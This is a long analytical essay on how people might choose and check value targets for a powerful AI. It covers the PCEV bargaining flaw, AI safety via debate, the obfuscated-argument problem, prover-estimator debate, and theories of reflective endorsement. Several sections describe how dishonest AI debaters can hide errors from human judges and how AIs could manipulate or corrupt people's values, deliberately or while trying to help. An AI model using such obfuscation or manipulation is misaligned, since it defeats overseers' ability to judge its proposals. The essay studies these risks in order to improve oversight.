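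But the fanatics might care only about how badly everyone else does. If their satisfaction rises in proportion to other people's misery, they value the draw the same as a guaranteed future worth −0.01 to an ordinary person. They will refuse anything better for ordinary people, and ordinary people will refuse anything worse, so the only possible deal is worth −0.01. If hell is 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, that figure becomes about −99. This is close to Cederborg's case, and it doesn't require the fanatics to be good at bargaining.

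Two other disagreement points also have problems. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list alternatives for moral theories, including "doing nothing". If the AI did nothing when the talks failed, ordinary people would refuse any future worth less than 0, which rules out hell. But fanatics who can't bear other people's happiness would refuse any future worth more than 0, so the AI might never do anything for anyone. Another option is to start from the worst available outcome for each party. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two parties and two basic options, the Nash solution then gives the same odds as the random dictator. Here that means a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, which is worth −0.01 again.

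Cederborg prefers to restrict which wishes count. Under the rule he suggests, the AI would ignore a preference about an ordinary man called Steve unless it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approved of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would apply to preferences about anyone else. If a fanatic won the draw, the AI would ignore the wish to torture Steve. If a fanatic's win were therefore worth 0 to ordinary people, their expected value would rise from −0.01 to 0.99, and they would have almost no reason to make concessions.

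This would be a big improvement, but the rule has gaps. A fanatic who believes that torment saves souls could claim to be concerned for Steve's well-being. Because the rule is about preferences that refer to Steve, it could also miss people whose wishes just happen to ruin other people's lives, a case Yudkowsky's note covers. Cederborg claims that some protection like this is necessary but far from sufficient, and that it will often be unclear whether a given target has it.

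### How much the missed flaw proves

The flaw remained in the Arbital entry for about seven years. Cederborg concludes that flaws in targets are hard to notice and that a project could have adopted PCEV before anybody spotted this one.

The long delay in finding the flaw is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because it may be due as much to how few people were looking as to how hard the flaw was to see. Newberry and Ord restated the lottery rule in 2021 without warning about it, but they were writing about one person's moral doubts, where the rule does little harm. According to the joint post, nobody was analysing targets full time even after the flaw came to light. Anyone who had asked what a sadist's delegate would do could have found the problem with one line of arithmetic.

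Either explanation is a problem for an audience that relies on a proposal's reputation. PCEV was fairly prominent and well-intentioned, and its readers knew the subject well, but none of that revealed what the rule would do. An honest AI could propose a target with a similar flaw, and its audience might approve it for similar reasons.

### When a majority barely cares

Cederborg and Chi show that the obvious repair, replacing the lottery with majority rule, brings back the problem the lottery was meant to solve. They consider any AI that follows the Condorcet criterion, a principle from voting theory that an option must win if it would beat every other option in a two-way vote.

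Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI carries it out. If each member of the majority gains 0.01 and each member of the minority loses 100, the total gain for every 100 people is 0.51 and the total loss is 4,900. The criterion depends only on how many people prefer each option, not on how much they gain or lose.

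Majorities oppress minorities in ordinary politics too. But no government can suddenly start crushing 49% of the population without risk or other drawbacks, and the 51% rarely agree about everything. A powerful AI could remove those drawbacks. Cederborg and Chi also think solid majorities would matter more if the AI acted on extrapolated wishes.

The example shows that a familiar and respectable voting principle offers a minority no protection if the majority slightly prefers to harm it. It doesn't show that any real majority would want to. People who barely care about a minority might just as easily have a slight preference for leaving it alone.

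PCEV is flawed because people gain influence by wanting very badly to hurt others. Majority rule has the opposite flaw of giving no extra weight to people who want very badly not to be hurt.

### Why not let an obedient AI choose?

If people are this bad at spotting flaws, it's natural to ask a smarter, obedient AI what humanity wants or which target would be best for everyone.

Cederborg replies that such a question has no answer until someone decides how to settle disagreements, including disagreements about how to settle disagreements. The lottery and majority rule are two ways to do this, and they lead to very different futures. An AI that can say what "we" want must already be using such a method. If its makers chose the method, they had to analyse it before they built the AI. If they didn't, the AI picked it up in a way nobody intended, and there's no particular reason to trust it.

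The AI could instead act as an assistant that discusses targets with people and leaves the decision to them. This is safe only if the AI explains things without manipulating anyone, so its makers need workable definitions of "explanation" and "understanding". Replying to a reader of the joint post, Cederborg shows how hard this is with an example. Bob asks a factual question, and the AI predicts that a straight answer would overturn his entire morality. A slightly vague answer would change him much less, but in a different direction. Refusing to answer and honestly telling him why would severely distress him. Every option affects Bob's values, and someone has to decide which of them count as explaining.

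Definitions like these might work well while the AI is shutting down rival projects, then fail when the conversation turns to targets. A user could come away convinced that humanity needs PCEV. The AI wouldn't notice anything wrong, because it has no standard of its own for what makes a target bad, and by its definitions it would have obeyed every instruction and tried to explain everything.

I would split this argument in two, but only one half holds up fully.

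Choosing how to settle disagreements is a value judgement, and no amount of intelligence will turn it into a technical problem with a single right answer. An AI assistant could still help. To expose the danger in PCEV, it would only have to work out that the bargaining could end in torture and tell the user, who could then decide what to do. This depends on the AI describing the outcome honestly and clearly, but it doesn't require a finished theory of what humanity wants. Cederborg and Chi accept that a carefully built assistant might speed up the work of analysing targets, but they deny that anyone can count on it to make that work unnecessary.

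### Objections and replies

The danger from fanatics under PCEV depends on their share of the population multiplied by the badness of hell. Critics of the PCEV case often say that true fanatics are rare, so their delegates would have few votes. If one person in a million is a fanatic and hell is 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, ordinary people do lose almost nothing. But Cederborg sees no clear limit to how bad a hell a superintelligent AI could devise. The critics' objection would succeed if suffering could never be much more intense than happiness, which might be true of minds redesigned for well-being. Nobody knows whether it is, so rarity alone doesn't make PCEV safe.

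Another objection is that people who want others tortured forever are confused and would give up the wish if they knew more and thought longer. Cederborg answers with the example of two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff says he does too, but he assumes that everyone would protect animals if they were better informed. When he learns that many fully informed people would still choose to eat meat after long reflection, he decides that they deserve punishment. Nobody could tell the two men apart in an ordinary political debate, yet PCEV would give Jeff far more power than Todd.

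Jeff is an invented example, which shows that learning more could make someone crueller but not how common such people are. The objection may be right about most fanatics, but a project that relied on it would risk everyone's future on a psychological prediction that it couldn't test beforehand.

Some critics doubt that analysing targets will matter, because developers are more likely to build AI that follows instructions. Cederborg replies that a sovereign AI could still come after one of these. Arbital recommends that order, saying a project should first build an AI for limited tasks and attempt CEV only later.

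Even if the limited AI stopped every rival project, it might not give people much time to analyse targets. In one of Cederborg and Chi's scenarios, a coalition of governments controls it and launches a sovereign AI before an election can break the coalition up. In another, voters control it, and a shrinking majority acts while it is still a majority. People in either position would probably choose the best-regarded target available, but a known flaw might make some of them hesitate.

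This reply shows that instruction-following AI doesn't make the analysis pointless, but not how urgent the analysis is. One reader of the joint post expects governments and militaries to be extremely reluctant to hand over power irreversibly, even to an AI they believed shared their values. He supports the research but isn't convinced that people already working on AI safety should switch to it. Both sides are guessing about how governments would behave, and Cederborg's scenarios show only that a rushed launch is possible.

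Another reader says that nobody should ever build a sovereign AI. Cederborg's reply works well because it doesn't need to dispute this. If every such project is a bad idea, showing a team that its target would lead to disaster is one more way to stop the project. People who want a sovereign AI soon and people who never want one can therefore look for the same flaws in a target.

### What analysis can deliver

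Cederborg and Chi expect progress to come from a cycle in which someone proposes a target, someone else finds a critical flaw, and the proposal is revised. They don't promise a good target, but finding a flaw makes a bad one less likely to be adopted, even if nobody knows what a good one would look like. Yudkowsky's note has probably made PCEV less likely to be adopted, since a team capable of building it would presumably read the basic texts first.

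Arbital's warning about a dozen versions of CEV suggests that the target that survives this cycle may be the one with the best-hidden flaws. Cederborg's search for necessary features partly addresses this problem. If every safe target must give Steve some influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts, then people can reject any target that clearly doesn't, including ones nobody has proposed yet, without having to imagine the disaster it would cause. A target that does give Steve this influence could still be terrible for some other reason.

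## The view that checking a proposal is easier than inventing it

The flaw in PCEV took about seven years to find, but once Cederborg had described it, anyone could confirm it with a line of arithmetic. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving think most hard problems are like this, in that people who could never write a good proposal can still recognise one, or at least see what is wrong with a bad one once someone points out the flaw.

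Christiano defended the claim in 2022 in a reply to Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could check the most important work an AI might do for them. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong and clearly too confident. His evidence came from ordinary research, where it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to test a new graphics chip than to build it. Few physicists could have come up with general relativity, but many could see how well it explained what they had observed. He thought the same was true in fuzzier subjects such as philosophy and alignment, though he admitted that the evidence there was less objective.

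Leike built a research plan on this idea in *alignment mvp* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI. He proposed building an AI just good and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to help with the rest of that research. He finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with one, and he wonders what the best of 100 AI-generated ideas would look like, or the best of 1,000,000. To people who distrust human judgment, he replies that if we can't evaluate an AI's proposals even with AI help, we can't evaluate human proposals either, so leaving the research to humans would fail too.

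I don't think the two routes are quite equal. By Armstrong's argument about search, the winner among a million ideas may just be one that reviewers misjudged. That danger is smaller with a researcher's single honest idea.

But reviewers can have AI help too. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, defends a plan in which people evaluate an AI's work with help from other AIs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second disputes one line of the trace, until they are arguing about which version of a software library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

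### A debate over a value model

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this kind of exchange into a game for training AIs. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a bad one. The method depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

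Suppose an AI has drafted a value model with 200 clauses for a country of ten million people. Clause 1 tells the AI to raise the share of residents who say, in a private yearly survey, that their lives are going well. One AI, Alice, says the country should adopt the draft, and the other, Bob, says it should not.

Bob's opening counterexample is that the AI could raise the share by letting unhappy people die when they fall ill, since dead people don't answer surveys. Alice replies that clause 12 forbids the AI to leave anyone worse off than they would have been without it. A judge who stopped here would side with Alice. But Bob points out that without the AI, nobody would have the new drugs it is going to invent, so withholding one from an unhappy patient doesn't break clause 12. Alice says that clause 40 requires the AI to share its medical discoveries. Bob says this covers only discoveries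 the AI has published, and that nothing requires it to publish any. Alice insists that clause 41 does. The judge reads clause 41, finds that the AI "may" publish its discoveries, and decides for Bob.

The judge has read four of the 200 clauses and hasn't had to forecast the country's future. The draft goes back for repair, though no one can tell from Bob's win whether the next draft will be good.

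A judge should wait for a debate to finish before deciding, as Irving and colleagues illustrate with a debate about where to go on holiday. Bali sounds better than Alaska because it is warmer. Alice then says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after each statement and been wrong. The debate should end only when one side no longer believes it could say anything that would change the judge's mind.

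A judge can also learn something from a short debate about arguments that nobody made. Alice wants to win, so if she had a better defence of the draft than clause 41, she should have used it. A debater who expects their opponent to find the flaw does best by not defending the draft at all.

### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human with a simple judge, H, that can follow any procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

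Working alone, H can answer the problems in a class called P. If one AI supplies an answer with supporting evidence, H can settle the larger class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With an opponent, the question becomes whether Alice can make a statement x that convinces H whatever reply y Bob gives:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question.

More turns add more layers to this formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

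Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range too large for anyone to check number by number. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts must also be false, and Bob points to a false one. She then splits that half in the same way, and after 100 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up correctly and test whether the final number is prime.

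Such a debate may still be long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for problems of this kind, the judge needs to look at only about log n places in the record of the debate, where n is the length of the question. If the question grows from a thousand bits to a million, the judge's reading roughly doubles.

This result would be very useful to anyone judging a value model with countless consequences, if its assumptions held. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge never makes a mistake on the final step, and that the question has a definite answer the judge's procedure can reach. It also allows a different judge to be chosen for each problem, whereas a country has to rely on its own people. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can settle whether people are good enough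 judges.

### Checking what you don't understand

Yudkowsky thinks people can't reliably check an advanced AI's proposals. In MIRI's *AGI ruin*, a list of difficulties, he argues that an AI's output passes through a huge and opaque stretch of the world before its real consequences appear, so people can't judge those consequences by reading the output. He also thinks that any output simple enough for people to check would be too weak to save the world. He grants that researchers could solve these problems with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but expects we'll get neither.

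John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that most of the expertise needed to check something is usually knowing what to look for. Someone who can't program can see that a program runs, but may not think to check whether anyone else could understand or modify the code. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between his views on AI and Christiano's.

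Wentworth uses household goods as an everyday example. People buy fridges and keyboards with faults they never thought to check for, such as bad ergonomics, because manufacturers supply the qualities that buyers can check. He expects that we will likewise get AI systems with easily checked qualities, but he doesn't think those include everything we need, or even everything we need to survive.

Christiano replied that he had claimed checking is *easier* than inventing, and that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is *easy*. A badly designed keyboard is evidence against Christiano's claim only if designing a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the fault.

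I think Christiano is right that checking is easier than inventing, but that is enough only for some purposes. A research team using Leike's plan can send bad work back and try again, so it gains a lot from being better at checking than at inventing. People about to hand the future to a sovereign AI need to be reliable checkers, because they can't undo the decision. Someone who catches 60% of fatal flaws and could write a sound value model only 1% of the time is much better at checking than at inventing. They should still not approve anything irreversible, because they would miss 40% of fatal flaws.

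Deception makes checking a proposal even harder. Even an honest error can go unnoticed for years, as when mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Christiano accepts that someone could set out to build a chip that only seems useful, but he thinks this is much harder than building a useful one, and that recognising a good argument against the fake is easier than coming up with one. This is persuasive about chips, since buyers can run them, but nobody can run a value model for a sovereign AI before adopting it, so people would have to identify a bad one from arguments alone.

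### Errors that neither debater can find

So far Bob has always known where the flaw was. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people played the debate game, some of them arguing for answers they knew to be false. These dishonest debaters could often make an argument so long that neither side could locate the error, though both knew there was one. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

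They illustrate it with RSA-2048, an enormous number made by multiplying two primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says that there are no factors below some number X, and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but not which, since knowing would help her find the factors. So she can only say that there is an error somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her proof that the test works.

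Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool anyone, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and reject arguments of that type. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been using. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could argue for the wrong answer to any of them in a way that looked just like an honest argument. The debater chooses a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. By repeating this many times, a debater with a false answer gets plenty of believable false claims to build on.

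Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In one example, around 30 steps covered less than half of the honest argument, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right verdict.

In our debate over the 200 clauses, Alice divides the population into 1,000 groups and claims that the repaired draft leaves none of them miserable. Bob has seen many such drafts and knows that this one leaves a group miserable, but he can't tell which. If the judge examines 50 groups chosen at random, the chance of finding that group is only 5%. Otherwise, the judge can't distinguish Bob from a debater who is objecting to a good draft.

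The PSPACE theorem avoids this by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power, which he would use to find the miserable group. When the debaters' computing power is limited, Barnes and Christiano think we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources.

*Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2024) gives a method that stops obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

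### Betting on where the error is

In the prover-estimator debate proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until the question is small enough for a person to answer. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, but loses if she got the direction wrong.

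Suppose Alice claims that the draft treats all ten regions of the country well, when it fails one of them and neither debater knows which. In the old game Bob had to name the region and would usually have been wrong. Now he can say that exactly one region fares badly, with a 90% chance for each region that it isn't the one. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for some region, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten:

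0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice no longer gains anything by hiding the error. But if all ten regions do well and she knows it, the same bet gains her 0.1 every time. This example simplifies the real game, in which the early rounds compare Bob's estimates with each other and only the last round uses a person's answer.

The proof shows that an honest prover can win whatever the estimator does, provided she knows the answers to the smaller claims and her argument is stable. It also shows that some estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power than she has, even if her argument is unstable.

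An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. These favourable studies would stop being a majority only if at least a quarter of them were worthless, so ρ = 4.

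There are several reasons not to rely on this result too heavily:

- The estimator's cost contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.
- The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers. Training would have to find one some other way.
- The guarantee is about averages over many questions. A country adopts a target for a sovereign AI once.
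- An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

Stability may also be missing where we most need it. If Soares is right that one failed part can ruin nearly all the rest, "this value model is good" is true only if every important part of it is right, and doubts about the parts add up. If a million consequences must all be acceptable, Alice can split them in half 20 times, but ρ is 2 at each split, so a useful training signal would take on the order of 2²⁰, or about a million, debates. That is no better than checking consequences at random. A claim like "most residents will be better off" is much more like the drug studies.

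At least the method fails in the safer direction. If Alice has a good value model but only a fragile argument for it, she loses, and the country doesn't get the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is unavoidable, because their game provides no way to distinguish a fragile argument for something true from a fragile argument for something false.

### When the question is one of value

After the drafters repair the survey clause and the medical clauses, Bob raises another concern. Under the new draft, he says, the AI will offer young people in the mountain villages better lives in the cities. Nearly all of them will accept and be glad they did. Within 40 years the villages will be empty and three languages will have died out. Alice agrees with all of this and still thinks the country should adopt the draft.

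| Claim | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| The AI would make this offer | Read the clauses, or test a weaker AI on small cases |
| Most young villagers would accept | Ask them, or study villages where something similar has happened |
| They would be glad 40 years later | Partly from people who left long ago, but fully only by waiting |
| The better lives are worth the loss of the languages | No answer key |

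The first three are predictions, and debate can help with them as it does with computer code. Much of what people call disagreement about values is disagreement about predictions like these. Once Bob establishes that the villages will empty, the judge may reject the draft without a theory of what languages are worth.

When the facts don't settle a question, the game relies on the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that their proofs assume are correct. This is plainly an idealisation for a question like whether a bridge will hold, but it is more reasonable for a question of value, because the standard there is the audience's own fully informed judgment.

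But a judge who hears only one line of argument hasn't seen all the consequences. Irving and colleagues worry about this, and suggest letting one debater sum up all the considerations while the other attacks any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but they aren't sure it works otherwise. For example, if a proposal would raise incomes but cause languages to die out, people may not subtract a fixed price for each language from the gain in income, because they may care far more about losing the third language than the first.

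The same paper says someone could easily believe that debate works for telling pictures of cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, since judges may refuse to be argued out of a wrong moral sentiment. One remedy it proposes for biased judges is a majority vote among several, which helps when judges make independent mistakes about the facts. But if city people outnumber villagers and care less about the languages, the vote only shows which group is larger.

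In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith finds a similar division in Leike's plan. Carlsmith wants AIs that do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and one of his main concerns is whether people could tell if the work was good. He worries most about conceptual research, meaning work that experiments and formal methods don't help much to evaluate. In a comment on the paper, he says that much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad. He thinks their record in philosophy and futurism is worse.

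AI systems have already had some success with the part that is easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AIs propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods reduced them significantly, which the researchers could tell because public benchmarks already measured each behaviour. An AI could use similar methods to improve its prediction of how many villagers would leave, but no benchmark measures whether the country should let the villages empty.

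## The view that what people endorse after good reflection is what they value

On this view, people's approval after good reflection is what makes something valuable, while the other views allow approval and value to differ. For example, whether a country should let its mountain villages empty may have no answer beyond what its people would conclude if they thought about it well enough. If so, an AI's proposal that still convinces them after good reflection can't be wrong by their standards.

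Philosophers have built two families of theory on this idea. Ideal-observer theories define what is good by how a fully informed, clear-headed person would respond to it. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, describes a version in which a person's good is whatever that person would desire with full information or full experience. Constructivist theories start from the values people already hold and define the right answer as the conclusion sound reasoning would reach from them.

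*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) states a version that covers much of both. In this version, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would care about it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the facts or resolving contradictions. Without the "because", reflection might just be a good way of detecting values that exist anyway, and it could fail to detect them.

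The best case for the view starts from the fact that people can be mistaken about what they value. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot. In another, Giovanni holds three inconsistent beliefs: that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. So what people currently want doesn't determine what they value. If there are no objectively correct values either, the only standard left for correcting Alfred and Giovanni is what they would endorse if they were better informed and more consistent.

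On this view, most of the proposals that worry Armstrong and Cederborg are still bad. An inspector who falls for a siren world makes Alfred's kind of mistake, because he doesn't know about the suffering in it. So did the readers who found PCEV reasonable without working out what a fanatic's delegate would do. The view rules out complaints only when people know all the consequences, have heard all the arguments, and are still happy with the result. A critic might object that these people would have refused earlier, by their judgment at the time. Defenders can reply that they had thought about it less then.

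### Which influences count as reflection

A blow to the head can change what someone cares about, but nobody thinks the change reveals what they valued all along. Defenders of the view therefore need to say which influences count as good reflection and which as manipulation.

Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, shows why this is hard. Hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, but most people object to brainwashing someone into obediently betraying every ideal they used to have. These are different things for now, because no human can rewrite most other people's goals in ten minutes of talk. An AI might be able to, and then the pleasant conversation would also be brainwashing. Asking people whether they mind such conversations doesn't help, since they approve without knowing what the conversation will do.

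Several tests for manipulation look promising, but each one lets some manipulation through or rejects some changes that seem fine.

| Test for a legitimate influence | What it catches | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It contains no falsehoods | Lies and forged evidence | A novel with no false claims or bad logic might still turn an altruist into an egoist |
| It couldn't have made people believe just anything | A pattern of pixels that can implant any belief | People grow attached to whichever home town they happen to have, and some harmful ideas may work only because of their content |
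| The person would agree to it beforehand, knowing the result | Armstrong's ten-minute conversation | Many Americans of 1800 would have refused to become people who accept interracial marriage |
| The person approves of it afterwards | Changes that people regret | Good brainwashing leaves people glad that it happened |

The novel and the home town are Carlsmith's examples. If we go by what people say beforehand, we tend to keep them as they are, but if we go by what they say afterwards, we tend to accept whatever has happened to them.

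Defining good reflection as whatever people would choose if they had reflected well is circular. Carlsmith compares it to choosing the best voting rule by holding a vote under the best voting rule. Many processes would meet this definition, including one that turns a person into a paperclip maximiser and leaves them convinced that they now understand what matters.

Another option is to use each person's present idea of good reflection, as CEV partly does by appealing to the people we wish we were. But a person's own views about good reflection conflict too, and their present idea may be a bad one. For example, they could agree to stare at the pixels.

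A defender can fairly reply that the line between manipulation and legitimate influence is real even if it is blurred. We can't say exactly how many hairs make a man bald, but there are bald men, and Armstrong's conversation is plainly manipulation once we know what it does. A blurred line is good enough for ordinary life, where few people look for influences near it. It is less reassuring when an AI searches for whatever wins agreement, because nobody has marked the unclear cases as forbidden.

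### Values that don't exist yet

In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong called human values "contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined". He thinks the first three problems are relatively easy to deal with and the main difficulty is that values are underdefined. Suppose a dubious politician wins an election and starts acting like an authoritarian. People think they should resist tyranny but put up with a disappointing election result until the next vote, and this situation has features of both. Someone who has never considered such a case has no preference about it yet.

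This is a difficulty for the view, which assumes that people already have a preference to work out through reflection. If they don't, whoever guides the reflection helps to create one. Armstrong would respond by avoiding futures so strange that our moral categories stop working, because he thinks such futures are more likely to be very bad than very good.

The idea that reflection removes people's errors depends on an assumption about what counts as an error. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute about a paper he co-wrote, which proves that nobody can work out both how rational someone is and what they want from behavior alone. A man who keeps gambling away his wages may love gambling, or he may hate it and have no self-control, so an AI that tries to correct him must first decide which is true.

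### How the order of arguments can choose the value

Elena, for example, hasn't made up her mind about the villages. She gives a 50% chance to the conclusion that keeping the three languages alive matters more, and 50% to the conclusion that the young people's better lives matter more. She is going to hear one argument for each. The argument for the languages is that when one dies, nobody can bring back the way of life that went with it. The argument for the young people is that no community has a claim on the lives of its children.

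Suppose each argument, taken at face value, multiplies the odds of its conclusion by four. Suppose also that Elena, like many sensible people, ignores any argument for a conclusion she already thinks is less than 30% likely, because she assumes the argument contains a mistake.

If she hears the argument for the languages first, her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, so she becomes 80% confident that the languages matter more. She then ignores the argument for the young people's side, because she gives that conclusion only a 20% chance. If she hears the arguments in the opposite order, she ends up 80% confident in the young people's side. Hearing both again wouldn't change her mind, because she has already counted one and still distrusts the other.

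Whoever sets the order therefore chooses what Elena values, without lying or leaving anything out. Even if her habit were less strict, and she let a distrusted argument double the odds of its conclusion, she would still finish at 67% for whichever side she heard first. The order stops mattering only when she gives both arguments full weight, and then she ends up undecided.

Elena could protect herself by asking a like-minded friend to hear the arguments in the opposite order. If they disagree afterwards, she will know that the order decided the matter. Checking every order gets harder with more arguments, since ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. She could instead try a random sample of orders, and worry less if nearly all of them led to the same conclusion. An AI that can choose any order of ten arguments has up to log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits of influence over her conclusion, compared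 with the 1.6 bits that Yudkowsky would allow his programmers. Its actual influence would be lower, because many orders would lead to the same conclusion.

Elena is invented, but Carlsmith expects something similar could happen to a person who eventually learns every fact and reads every book. Which book they read first might still determine the values they end up endorsing. Their choice of how to reflect might even depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast.

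### What if all the routes lead to the same place?

Defenders of this view might naturally hope that order doesn't matter much in the long run, so that any decent process of reflection leads a person to roughly the same values. Nobody has shown this. Even if different processes did lead to the same values, that wouldn't prove the reflection had gone well. Carlsmith worries that some harmful idea might win over every version of a person on the way to full information, however careful they were.

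Armstrong is suspicious when people who start with very different values all end up with similar ones, because they may have lost most of what they cared about. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says it is very easy to reach reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's values no longer conflict with each other, by having very simple values or caring about nothing. He would rather combine people's existing preferences in a messier way that keeps more of them.

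So it is good news if one person reaches the same conclusion by many routes, but less clearly good if everybody reaches the same conclusion.

Partial agreement among routes of reflection may be enough for many purposes. Carlsmith doubts that many reasonable routes would lead him to spend his life eating as many bricks as possible, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. An AI could similarly tell people that nearly every route leads them to reject one clause of a value model, and that their view of another clause depends on the route. That would be much more honest than presenting a single value model as what they "really" want.

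It would also leave them with a choice. Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand, and warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. On the view as first stated, the enhanced Carlsmith is right if the process that made him was good. Carlsmith ends up treating him as an adviser he can trust or ignore. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can simply reject that self.

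One reader of the essay adds that someone with no firm values can gain a lot by deferring to a process of reflection, but someone with strong convictions may give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result.

If Carlsmith is right, learning that good reflection would lead you to endorse a value model doesn't oblige you to adopt it. The challenge depends most on that obligation. Without it, people could refuse a proposal that survived reflection and not be mistaken. Reflection would still be useful, since most people would want to know what they would think if they were better informed.

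### Wei Dai's two problems

Someone who fully accepts the view still has to worry about how AIs will affect people's reflection. Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, points out that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and that people can design inputs to fool them. He sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable.

His first problem is that AIs may corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help. They could give people so much power, so quickly, that moral thinking can't keep up, or invent pleasures that some part of the mind can't resist, as in a much stronger form of video game addiction. They could also corrupt values through argument, perhaps at people's own request. An AI that tries to find out what people most want is searching for whatever they respond to most strongly, which may be one of the invalid but persuasive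 arguments that Soares warned about.

His second problem is that some AIs will corrupt values on purpose, because their owners gain from it or because the AIs have aims of their own. Dai thinks attackers have the advantage. An AI learning to manipulate people can easily measure its success by checking whether they have accepted the new values, but one learning to protect them has no such measure, since nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful information. People could cut themselves off from all outside contact, but they would also lose the conversations that help them think better.

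The attacker's advantage is greatest against people who are unsure of their values. A fanatic who is certain of his values can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind, but someone who thinks she still has things to learn can't do that without also blocking messages she might learn from.

Some of Dai's readers were unconvinced, and one asked how a person's values could be wrong by their own standard, a question that applies to the whole view. Dai answered that human values probably make sense only in a fairly small range of situations and produce more or less random answers outside it. He wouldn't treat such an answer as what someone really values, just as he wouldn't treat a preference caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain that way. He admitted that he had no exact theory of this, but his answer fits Armstrong's point that people have no settled preference about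 situations they have never considered.

Another reader argued that if people can recognise the situations that corrupt their values, they are safe, and if they can't, no one can solve the problem. But people can sometimes recognise such a situation before they enter it, even if they couldn't once they were in it. For example, a gambler may ask a casino to refuse him entry because he knows what he will want once he is inside.

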